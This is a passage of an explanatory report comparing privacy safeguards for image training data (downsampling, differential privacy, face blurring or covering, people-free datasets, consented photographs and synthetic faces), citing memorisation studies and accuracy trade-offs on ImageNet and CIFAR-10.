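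*Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) makes a similar conjecture, that most datasets in practical use are too large for a generator to start memorising within a reasonable training budget. This is reassuring for someone who trains on a million small pictures, but it concerns copying that is common enough to notice. Bonnaire and colleagues looked for copies among 10,000 generated pictures. Nasr and colleagues tested two published CIFAR-10 generators and found 232 and 301 different training pictures among about a million generated ones, or roughly two or three in every 10,000. A small sample can easily miss copies this rare, but they would still expose the people in them.

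Labels can also undo the protection that a large dataset gives. Gu and colleagues found no copies when they trained a generator on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures in the standard way. When they gave the pictures random labels, more than 65% of the generated pictures were copies. *Beyond Sample Copying* (2026) found that CIFAR-10 generators memorised more as the number of categories increased. Captions divide a dataset more finely than categories do, so a caption can make a small picture easier to extract, as well as name the person in it.

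Downsampling differs from the ways of degrading pictures that reduce memorisation, because it gives the network a fixed small picture that it can learn to copy exactly. *Does Generation Require Memorization?* (2025) describes methods that corrupt the training images, which reduce memorisation but often make the generated pictures worse. Its own method gives the network only noisy versions of the pictures for part of the training.

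### Classifiers and self-supervised networks

Most people who train on ImageNet make classifiers, which output a category instead of an image, so extracting training pictures from them is much harder. Membership inference, which tests whether a picture was in the training set, also works less well on classifiers. Nasr and colleagues detected over 70% of a diffusion model's CIFAR-10 training pictures, but under 20% for the best classifiers, when wrongly flagging 1% of unused pictures. Diffusion models often train for much longer, which may explain part of the difference. A student who publishes only a classifier's accuracy reveals almost nothing that an attacker could use.

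Networks trained by self-supervised learning fall between classifiers and generators. They learn without labels, typically by giving similar embeddings to different crops of the same picture. Other researchers use these embeddings for their own tasks. This training can teach a network to link one part of a photograph to another, such as a person to the place behind them.

Meehan, Bordes and colleagues (2023), in *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?*, measured this in networks trained on the face-blurred version of ImageNet. They call it "déjà vu" memorisation when a network retains details specific to one training picture, so that someone with another part of that picture can recover them. To distinguish this from ordinary knowledge of what tends to appear together, they used two networks:

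1. Divide ImageNet into three separate sets. Train the target network on the first set and a reference network on the second, and keep the third for comparison.
2. Take a picture from the first set and crop out a piece of background that does not include the labelled object.
3. Use the target network to find the pictures in the third set with the most similar embeddings, and guess the hidden object from their labels.
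4. Repeat step 3 with the reference network, which has never trained on that picture.

If both networks lead to the right answer, general knowledge is probably enough to reach it. For example, a basketball player's body suggests a basketball. If only the target network leads to the right answer, it has probably memorised the picture. In one case, the target network linked a patch of plain water to a black swan.

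With a method called VICReg, the guess was right only with the target network for more than 15% of the training pictures. The reverse happened for up to 5%, presumably by chance, so Meehan and colleagues conclude that the network had memorised at least 10%. The most confident 1% of guesses were nearly 95% accurate, so an attacker could tell which guesses to trust. The network had even retained whether a badger was European or American, although ImageNet's labels don't distinguish the two.

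Unlike copying by diffusion models, déjà vu hardly changed as the training set grew from 100,000 to 500,000 pictures. It tripled as training increased from 250 to 1,000 passes through the data. An ordinary classifier showed a much smaller effect than VICReg, and discarding VICReg's last few layers, as users often do, also reduced it considerably.

Low resolution would limit the detail someone could recover in this way, but a 32×32 picture still contains enough for a network to link a person's clothes to a beach. *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* (2024) reports higher memorisation scores on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, and suggests that this is because CIFAR-10 has smaller pictures and fewer of them. Because the datasets differ in both respects, the comparison is only weak evidence that small pictures are easier to memorise.

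### Training with a formal guarantee

Differential privacy limits how much any one picture can affect the finished model. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in a single picture. A training method M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible models:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) means a stronger privacy guarantee. The second number, δ (delta), allows a tiny chance of exceeding the limit set by ε. For ImageNet, researchers have set δ at about one in a million.

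Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that Ben's picture was in the training set. Ignoring δ, studying the model can raise that confidence to at most 73% if ε is 1, but to as much as 99.97% if ε is 8. A membership test that wrongly flags 1% of unused pictures can detect at most 2.7% of the training pictures if ε is 1 and 55% if ε is 4. If ε is 8, there is practically no limit. These are worst cases, and real attacks usually achieve less.

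Shrinking a picture does not provide this guarantee. It always turns the same photograph into the same small picture, and ordinary training places no proven limit on how much of that picture the model keeps. The usual way to obtain the guarantee is to change the training itself. In Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026), *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, the standard method, DP-SGD, works as follows:

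1. Choose a random group of pictures, giving each picture the same small chance of selection.
2. For each picture, calculate the gradient, a list of numbers that shows how to adjust the network to reduce its error on that picture.
3. Clip each gradient. If its length exceeds a chosen limit, scale it down to the limit.
4. Add the clipped gradients together, then add random noise in proportion to the limit.
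5. Adjust the network using the noisy result, and repeat with a new random group.

Suppose the limit on gradient length is 1 and an unusual picture has the gradient (3, 4), whose length is 5. Clipping reduces it to (0.6, 0.8). The picture can then change the total by at most 1, and the noise hides a change of that size. Software adds up the privacy loss from all the steps to obtain the final ε.

The guarantee still holds however the finished model is later used, but it normally covers one picture rather than one person. If Ben is in ten pictures, the ε for all ten together is ten times as high.

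*Machine Learning with Privacy for Protected Attributes* (2025) describes a variant of differential privacy that treats a blurred copy of each picture as public and protects only the remaining detail. This nearly formalizes the argument that low resolution protects privacy. By the data processing inequality, a network trained only on downsampled pictures perfectly protects the discarded detail, but it leaves the coarse picture unprotected.

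### How accurate private ImageNet models are

Clipping and noise make a network less accurate, and the drop on ImageNet is large. *Spectral Gradient Orthogonalization Improves Differentially Private Training at Scale* (2026) compared methods on full ImageNet-1k with the same network and training schedule. At an ε of 8, DP-SGD classified 24.6% of test images correctly, and a new method, DP-Muon, classified 27.3% correctly. Other researchers have done better with different networks and settings. *DP-MicroAdam* (2025) gives 39.2% as the best result at an ε of 8, and an updated version of *Position* (Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, 2022) gives 39.39%.

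| Unprotected pictures used first | ε for ImageNet | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None (DP-Muon) | 4 | 21.0% |
| None (DP-Muon) | 8 | 27.3% |
| None (best result in Tramèr and colleagues) | 8 | 39.4% |
| 4 billion web images | 1 | 86.8% |
| None, with no privacy protection for ImageNet | No guarantee | at least 86.7% |

Differentially private image generators have also been difficult to train. When Nasr and colleagues applied DP-SGD to their CIFAR-10 diffusion models, training failed even at an ε of about 50. Methods have improved since, and *DPImageBench* (2025) compares a range of private generators.

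Researchers usually avoid the loss of accuracy, as in the 86.8% result, by first training a network without protection on a large "public" dataset, then using differential privacy while adapting it to the sensitive pictures. The public dataset is sometimes downsampled ImageNet. Mokhtari and colleagues describe a network trained on 32×32 ImageNet without protection and then privately on CIFAR-10, where it reached 94.7% accuracy at an ε of 1, compared with about 57% for a network trained privately from scratch.

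### Whether scraped pictures count as public data

Tramèr and colleagues object to calling such models private when the first dataset comes from the web. The guarantee covers only the second dataset and gives the first, in their words, "absolutely no privacy". Like Ben, the people in the first dataset may never have agreed to this use. A company could adapt a network with an ε of 0.1 and advertise it as privacy-preserving, but the network could still reproduce someone's picture from the web, because the guarantee doesn't cover that picture.

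Tramèr and colleagues answer the defence that such pictures were already public by arguing that a model can spread information much further than an obscure web page. They compare this to doxxing, in which someone compiles a person's scattered details and posts them where they are easy to find. Their argument is strongest for generators and models that help people search for images, and weaker for a classifier that can only name a thousand kinds of object.

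A company could instead explain clearly what its guarantee covers. Tramèr and colleagues doubt that this would work, since differential privacy is hard to understand even with only one dataset, and people may not know which of their data counts as public. Their objection also applies to ordinary models trained on scraped data, but they consider it more serious when a company uses privacy as a selling point. That seems right, and researchers can address it fairly simply by naming the dataset that the guarantee covers and stating that the other dataset has no protection.

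Another solution is to pretrain on less sensitive public data. Google Research's *Applying Differential Privacy to Large Scale Image Classification* describes pretraining a model on Places365, a collection of landscapes and buildings, before training it on ImageNet, which was treated as the private dataset. Tramèr and colleagues suggest using carefully selected data or data from people who have agreed to its use, but note that much of the benefit of pretraining currently comes from enormous, unselected collections.

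They also question whether the impressive results would hold for sensitive pictures. Every category in CIFAR-10 also appears in ImageNet, so a network trained on ImageNet has little left to learn from CIFAR-10. In some experiments, the "private" dataset was ImageNet, which any researcher can download, and the "public" one was a collection Google has never released.

Later tests on medical images partly answer this second objection. Mokhtari and colleagues, who include Tramèr and Kamath, trained networks to detect eye disease at an ε of 3. Pretraining on 32×32 ImageNet raised the score from 66.4, the best without public data, to 79.2, on a scale where guessing scores 50 and a perfect network scores 100. It helped much less with chest X-rays in their tests. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) found large gains from pretraining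 on ImageNet for some chest X-ray collections, and larger gains from pretraining on other X-rays.

These results show that scraped photographs can be useful for private medical models, but they do not address whether the people in the photographs consented. Shrinking ImageNet to 32×32 before the unprotected stage limits the detail the final model can reveal about those people, though the guarantee that protects the patients still does not cover them.

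## Blurring, removing or replacing people, compared with shrinking the image

Shrinking a photograph to hide the people in it also removes detail from the objects a network is supposed to learn to recognize, such as a dog or a violin. Other safeguards alter only the faces, leave out every photograph that shows a person, or use images of people who have agreed to take part or who do not exist. Some of these reduce accuracy much less than shrinking does, but they protect against different privacy risks.

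### Altering faces or altering everything

Face obfuscation blurs, pixelates or covers only the boxes that a detector has drawn around faces. Everything else stays sharp, including clothes, tattoos, the house in the background and any faces the detector missed. Those missed faces are why CommonPool's download script leaves faces visible in about 100 million images or more.

Shrinking an image needs no face detector, and it works best on the small faces that detectors tend to miss. It works poorly on close portraits, because software can often still recognise the faces at 64×64, but detectors find these faces easily and a grey rectangle hides them completely. Blurring or covering faces at full size and then shrinking the image deals with both cases. The researchers who trained generators on shrunken copies of the face-blurred ImageNet did this, though not necessarily for privacy.

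*A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* warns that a face detector used alone would probably give more privacy to people from majority groups, because automated face analysis has known racial and gender biases. This is one reason the ImageNet team paid crowd workers to correct the detector's boxes, although it meant that more strangers looked at the faces.

With either method, someone has to handle the sharp original first. The survey *Face De-Identification* notes this drawback for all methods that alter a picture after it is taken. The survey also treats hiding the face as only one part of hiding a person, since body shape can identify people too.

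### What blurring or covering faces costs

The ImageNet team measured how hiding faces affected the accuracy of 15 networks, from AlexNet to much deeper recent designs. They trained each network on the original ImageNet-1k, on a version with blurred faces and on a version with covered faces, and tested it on pictures altered in the same way. They repeated every run three times. To cover a face, they filled its box with the average colour of the training images, a mid-grey.

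The next table gives the average results. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test pictures for which the network's first guess is right. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the right category is among the network's five best guesses.

| Measure | Original faces | Blurred faces | Covered faces | Loss from blurring, by network | Loss from covering, by network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy | 70.0% | 69.4% | 69.1% | 0.2 to 1.0 points | 0.6 to 1.2 points |
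| Top-5 accuracy | 89.1% | 88.6% | 88.4% | 0.1 to 0.7 points | 0.3 to 1.0 points |

The team's main claim, that accuracy drops by at most one percentage point, refers to top-5 accuracy. Covering faces lowered some networks' top-1 accuracy by slightly more than that. Every network lost a little accuracy, as one would expect when 83% of the pictures have no face to alter.

Blurring faces reduces accuracy more for objects that people hold or wear near their faces. In pictures of harmonicas, faces cover 29% of the object's area on average, and blurring them lowered top-5 accuracy for that category by 8.9 points. Accuracy fell by 8.7 points for masks and 6.0 for snorkels. Maps of the parts of each picture the network relied on showed that it no longer relied on the harmonica or mask in some of the blurred pictures.

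Some of the larger changes in accuracy have little to do with faces. Blurring lowered top-1 accuracy for Eskimo dogs by 12.8 points and raised it for Siberian huskies by 16.9, though few pictures of either breed show a person. The breeds look so alike that the network distinguishes them almost arbitrarily, and retraining it on blurred images happened to shift its predictions toward huskies. Top-5 accuracy barely changed for either breed.

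Many people use ImageNet only to pretrain a network before fine-tuning it on a smaller dataset for another task. The team tested on four tasks whether blurring or covering faces affects this use. In scene recognition, one network scored 57.8% after pretraining on the original faces, 57.9% with blurred faces and 57.8% with covered ones. Networks pretrained on the altered images also detected people in photographs as well as those pretrained on the originals.

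Results varied on the fourth task, recognising facial attributes such as smiles and glasses. After pretraining on blurred faces, AlexNet's score fell from 55.5 to 50.7, and ShuffleNet, a small network, lost 3.1 points. The other six networks did about as well or better. The team concludes that obfuscation does not harm pretraining. The evidence for this is good for objects and scenes but noisier for faces.

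### Single-colour faces and added noise

Mahloujifar and colleagues, whose attack recovered digits and number plates from blurred images but not from pixelated ones, also compared the drawbacks of each method. They trained the same network, ResNet-50, on five versions of ImageNet.

| Treatment of faces | Top-1 accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.85% | |
| One average colour for the whole face | 75.36% | 0.49 points |
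| DP-Pix (4×4 blocks plus noise) | 75.33% | 0.52 points |
| Black box | 75.09% | 0.76 points |
| Gaussian blur | 74.98% | 0.87 points |

They describe blur as the most accurate of the four methods, yet it came last in this test. Neither ranking is very reliable. With 50,000 test pictures, each figure has a standard error of about 0.2 points from the choice of pictures alone, and retraining a network can shift its accuracy by a similar amount. The table does show that all four methods reduce accuracy by less than one point. Since blur is also the easiest to reverse, there is little reason to prefer it for ImageNet.

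The methods reduce performance more when the task concerns bodies. In a test of dense pose estimation, which matches each pixel of a person to a point on a body model, the score fell from 63.5 to between 61.0 and 61.7. Reducing each face to one colour left ImageNet accuracy unchanged at 64.83% for a model trained on 2.1 billion captioned web images.

DP-Pix, which Liyue Fan proposed in 2019, works as follows:

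1. Pixelate the face.
2. Add random noise to each block, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
3. Blur the result so that it looks smoother.

The "DP" stands for differential privacy. Differentially private training adds noise while the network learns, whereas DP-Pix adds it to the picture before anyone releases the data. The noise makes it possible to prove a limit on how easily someone could tell two people apart. Mahloujifar and colleagues state it in terms of the Rényi divergence D, the measure they also used to compare blur with pixelation:

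D ≤ α · W² / σ²

α is the same number as in the definition of D, and W measures how much the pixel values in one person's pictures would have to change to turn them into the other person's. Doubling the noise divides the limit by four.

The noise in their tests was too weak for this limit to offer much protection. They set σ, the standard deviation of the noise, to 0.04, presumably on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Suppose two faces in black-and-white photographs become 4×4 grids that differ by 0.1 in every block. Each block then differs by 2.5 standard deviations, and over all 16 blocks the grids are ten standard deviations apart. Someone who knew both faces could almost always tell which one a noisy grid came from.

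Their tests on handwritten digits support this. With each digit reduced to a 4×4 grid, their trained classifier could read 83.5% of the digits without the noise and 80.9% with it. It could read only 22% when each digit was reduced to a single shade, compared with 10% for guessing, so the size of the blocks mattered far more than the noise. Filling a face with a single colour seems better than DP-Pix because it lowers accuracy no more and reveals only an average colour, though that colour may still hint at skin tone.

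### What shrinking costs

The 2017 experiments by Chrabaszcz and colleagues allow a fairly direct comparison between sizes, because several of their networks had similar numbers of parameters.

| Parameters in the network | Top-1 accuracy at 16×16 | At 32×32 | At 64×64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 23.0% | 32.0% | 37.7% |
| 1.6 to 2.3 million | 33.4% | 43.1% | 50.2% |
| 6 to 10 million | 40.1% | 54.6% | 60.5% |
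| 37 million | not tested | 59.0% | 67.7% |

Shrinking images from 64×64 to 32×32 lowered accuracy by 6 to 9 points, and shrinking them further to 16×16 lowered it by another 9 to 15. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not train the same kind of network on full-size images, so their figures do not show how much shrinking to 64×64 lowers accuracy.

Many current image networks are vision transformers, which cut a picture into square patches and process each patch as one unit. Patches are usually 16 pixels wide, so a 64×64 picture yields only 16 patches, compared with 196 for a 224×224 picture. In *Scaling Laws in Patchification*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried smaller patches, down to single pixels, on a related type of network that needs less computation to process long sequences.

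| Size of picture | Top-1 accuracy with 16-pixel patches | Top-1 accuracy with single pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 224×224 | 82.6% | 84.6% |
| 128×128 | 79.0% | 82.4% |
| 64×64 | 69.2% | 80.9% |

Shrinking images to 64×64 lowered accuracy by 13.4 points when the network processed them in the usual patches, but by only 3.7 when it processed them as single pixels. Most of the apparent loss therefore came from using a network poorly suited to small images. The true loss from shrinking may be a little smaller, because Wang and colleagues gave the networks for larger images extra stages of training.

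A test in *XCiT* (2021) gives similar evidence. It kept the number of patches at 256 by making them smaller as the image shrank. The same network scored 80.7% at 256×256, 79.7% at 112×112 and 78.2% at 80×80.

The best evidence for images close to 32×32 comes from *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (Nguyen, Assran and colleagues, 2024). Its transformer reached 76.1% accuracy on 28×28 images when it treated each pixel as a unit, 6.7 points below the 82.8% that a network of the same size scored at 224×224 with ordinary patches. The 28×28 result is still well above the 59.0% that a good network reached at 32×32 in 2017.

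A network also has to train on small pictures to do well on them. *Resolution Switchable Networks for Runtime Efficient Image Recognition* (2020) cites a ResNet-50 trained only at 224×224, whose accuracy fell from 77.1% to 67.7% when it was tested at 128×128. The accuracy of a version trained for several sizes fell only from 79.3% to 76.3%. Someone who tests an existing network on shrunken pictures will therefore overestimate the unavoidable loss of accuracy.

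However, recovering the accuracy takes much more computing time. A network that treats each pixel of a 64×64 picture as a unit has to process 4,096 units, 21 times the 196 that an ordinary network processes for a full-size picture. In timings by Wang and colleagues, even 3,136 units took 15 times as much processor time as 196. A researcher who shrinks pictures to save computing time would lose that saving.

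Some of these figures also have a privacy problem, because "training at 64×64" can mean two things. Chrabaszcz and colleagues shrank each whole photograph once and stored the result. Nguyen and colleagues cropped the photographs and then resized the crops, as is common in training. If the software shrinks a whole photograph from 500 pixels wide to 64, a face 60 pixels wide ends up about 8 pixels wide. If it first cuts out a piece 125 pixels wide around the face and shrinks that to 64, the face ends up about 31 pixels wide. The network never receives more than 64×64 pixels at once, but it can still learn from recognisable faces. Anyone who relies on low resolution for privacy should shrink the whole photograph before cropping it.

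With a suitable network, shrinking images to 64×64 lowers accuracy by about 4 points and shrinking them to roughly 30×30 lowers it by about 7, while covering every face lowers it by about 1. For someone worried only about face recognition, covering faces preserves more accuracy and is more reliable, if the detector works well. Shrinking is worth the greater loss of accuracy only if someone also needs to hide small print, badges and faces that the detector missed.

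### Leaving people out

Asano and colleagues doubted that blurring was enough, because context can still identify a person and a reverse image search can use the rest of the picture to find the unblurred original. So they built PASS, a pretraining dataset of images without people.

PASS started with 100 million Flickr photographs and kept the 17 million whose licence allows any use that credits the photographer. Discarding damaged and single-colour files left 10 million, and removing pictures in which software detected a face or body left 6 million. Taking at most 80 pictures from any one photographer reduced the set to about 1.5 million, which paid annotators then checked by eye.

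The annotators looked for people, body parts, names, identity documents, number plates and signatures, as well as offensive content. They flagged about 2% of the pictures that the software had let through, or roughly 30,000. The final dataset has about 1.4 million pictures, slightly more than ImageNet-1k.

PASS has no labels, so it suits only self-supervised learning. Asano and colleagues used self-supervised learning to pretrain a network on ImageNet, on ImageNet without its pictures of people, and on PASS. The first four rows of the next table give the percentage correct when they kept the pretrained network fixed and trained only a simple classifier on top of it for the new task. The last two rows give a score out of 100 after they retrained the whole network.

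| Task | ImageNet | ImageNet without people | PASS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising scenes | 50.1 | 50.6 | 52.8 |
| Identifying dried plants | 42.3 | 42.5 | 46.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.6 | 90.7 | 81.0 |
| ImageNet's own categories | 67.5 | 65.6 | 59.5 |
| Detecting people | 55.5 | 55.4 | 55.5 |
| Dense pose estimation | 65.0 | 64.8 | 64.9 |

Models trained on PASS did better on scenes and plants than models trained on ImageNet, but much worse on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet itself. The poor results had more to do with the pictures' subjects than with the absence of people. Removing people from ImageNet changed little. Training on a version of PASS that included people raised the score on ImageNet's categories by only 0.2 points, while training on a version whose subjects resembled ImageNet's raised it by 2.9 points.

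The last two rows are the most surprising, since a network first trained on images without people learned to detect people just as well after retraining on COCO, a smaller collection that includes many people. PASS therefore reduces the number of people whose pictures a project uses, but a project about people still needs some.

Removing people is much more damaging when a network learns from labels. Leaving out the pictures of people lowered such a network's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.3% to 69.1%. More than a hundred categories, such as bridegroom, lost over half their pictures. In the ImageNet team's test, covering the faces lowered the same type of network's accuracy by only 0.6 points.

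PASS also contains some personal information. The licence requires users to credit the photographers, and about 552,000 of the pictures have a recorded location, so a picture of an empty garden can be linked to a name and possibly a home address. Asano and colleagues acknowledge that some harmful pictures may remain in the dataset too.

### Photographs taken with consent

A project that needs pictures of people can ask for their consent. In 2025, Sony's AI division released the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), a set of 10,318 photographs for testing whether computer vision works equally well for different groups. Scimex's *New photo dataset aims to help spot AI biases responsibly* reports that the photographs show almost 2,000 people from 81 countries or regions, who received details of the project and its risks before agreeing. They can withdraw their consent. Sony AI's *What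 is FHIBE?* states that the company paid them and the people who labelled and checked the pictures.

This is the only safeguard here that directly addresses Ben's complaint that nobody asked him. It doesn't hide anyone, because the faces have to be visible for the tests to work. The participants have accepted the risk of being recognized, which the people in ImageNet never had the chance to do. If a participant withdraws, everyone who has a copy of the picture still has to delete it.

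The main obstacle is cost. According to *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Sony paid nearly $308,500 for 28,703 pictures and kept 36% of them, so each picture it kept cost about $30. Quality checks, legal services and a data platform added around $450,000, and 25 staff worked on the project at least part-time.

Replacing the 243,198 pictures in ImageNet-1k that contain a face would cost about $7.3 million at $30 each, before any fixed costs. A large company could afford that, but most university groups could not, and no one could afford to do the same for billions of pictures. Getting consent is therefore most practical for test sets and for small collections used in fine-tuning, perhaps after pretraining on a dataset like PASS.

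### Synthetic people and synthetic pictures

An image generator can replace each face in a photograph with a generated one, or generate the whole picture, so that the images still include people but don't show anyone real.

Replacing a face looks more natural than covering it, but it needs a detector, as blurring does, and leaves clothes and surroundings visible. The new face should not resemble the original person or anyone else. *Face De-Identification* describes some methods that let the holder of a secret key restore the original face, for uses such as criminal investigations, but this would be a needless risk for a public dataset.

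Mahloujifar and colleagues did not test generated faces. They point out that a generator may be too slow for a large dataset, and that its training pictures can create a privacy problem. A generator must learn from a great many real faces to produce convincing ones, and those may have come from the web without consent. It may also have memorised some of them, as Stable Diffusion had. In the worst case, software could replace Ben's face in a beach photograph with the face of another stranger who never agreed to be there.

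A wholly generated dataset has the same weakness, but it reduces the number of copies of real photographs in circulation. If a thousand laboratories train on generated pictures, only the maker of the generator needs to handle the real photographs. Most generated pictures also have no original on the web for anyone to find. These advantages do not make up for the missing consent of the people whose photographs were used to train the generator.

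Training the generator only on photographs of people who have agreed would solve that problem, but FHIBE's 2,000 participants are presumably too few. Differentially private training would limit what the generator could reveal about any one picture, but it still makes generators much worse. Anyone who offers synthetic people as a privacy safeguard should therefore state which photographs the generator was trained on.

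### The safeguards side by side

The next table treats each safeguard on its own, though researchers can combine several of them.

| Safeguard | Face recognition | Other cues | Finding the original | Leakage from the trained model | Consent | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking the whole picture | Hides small faces but not close portraits | Hides small print; clothing, pose and setting remain | Easy for anyone who has the originals | Limited to coarse pictures | Still missing | About 4 points lost at 64×64 and 7 at 28×28 |
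| Blurring faces | Partly reversible; fails where the detector misses | Remain sharp | Easy | Sharp surroundings can leak | Still missing | Up to 1 point lost |
| Covering faces or using one colour | Strong where the detector works | Remain sharp | Easy | Sharp surroundings can leak | Still missing | About 1 point lost |
| Leaving people out | Strong, apart from people missed in checking | Few, apart from photographers' names and locations | Possible, but shows no person | Little about people to leak | Rarely needed from people shown | Similar for many pretraining tasks; large loss with labels |
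| Using people who consent | None | None | The original is in the dataset | Possible, with participants told of the risks | Given, and can be withdrawn | No loss of detail, but too expensive for large training sets |
| Replacing faces with generated ones | Strong if the new face resembles nobody real | Remain sharp | Easy | Surroundings and the generator's training faces can leak | Missing, unless everyone agreed, including those the generator learned from | Not tested in the studies above |
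| Generating whole pictures | Strong unless the generator copies a real person | Mostly invented | Usually no original exists | Memorised training pictures can leak | Depends on the generator's training pictures | Not tested in the studies above |
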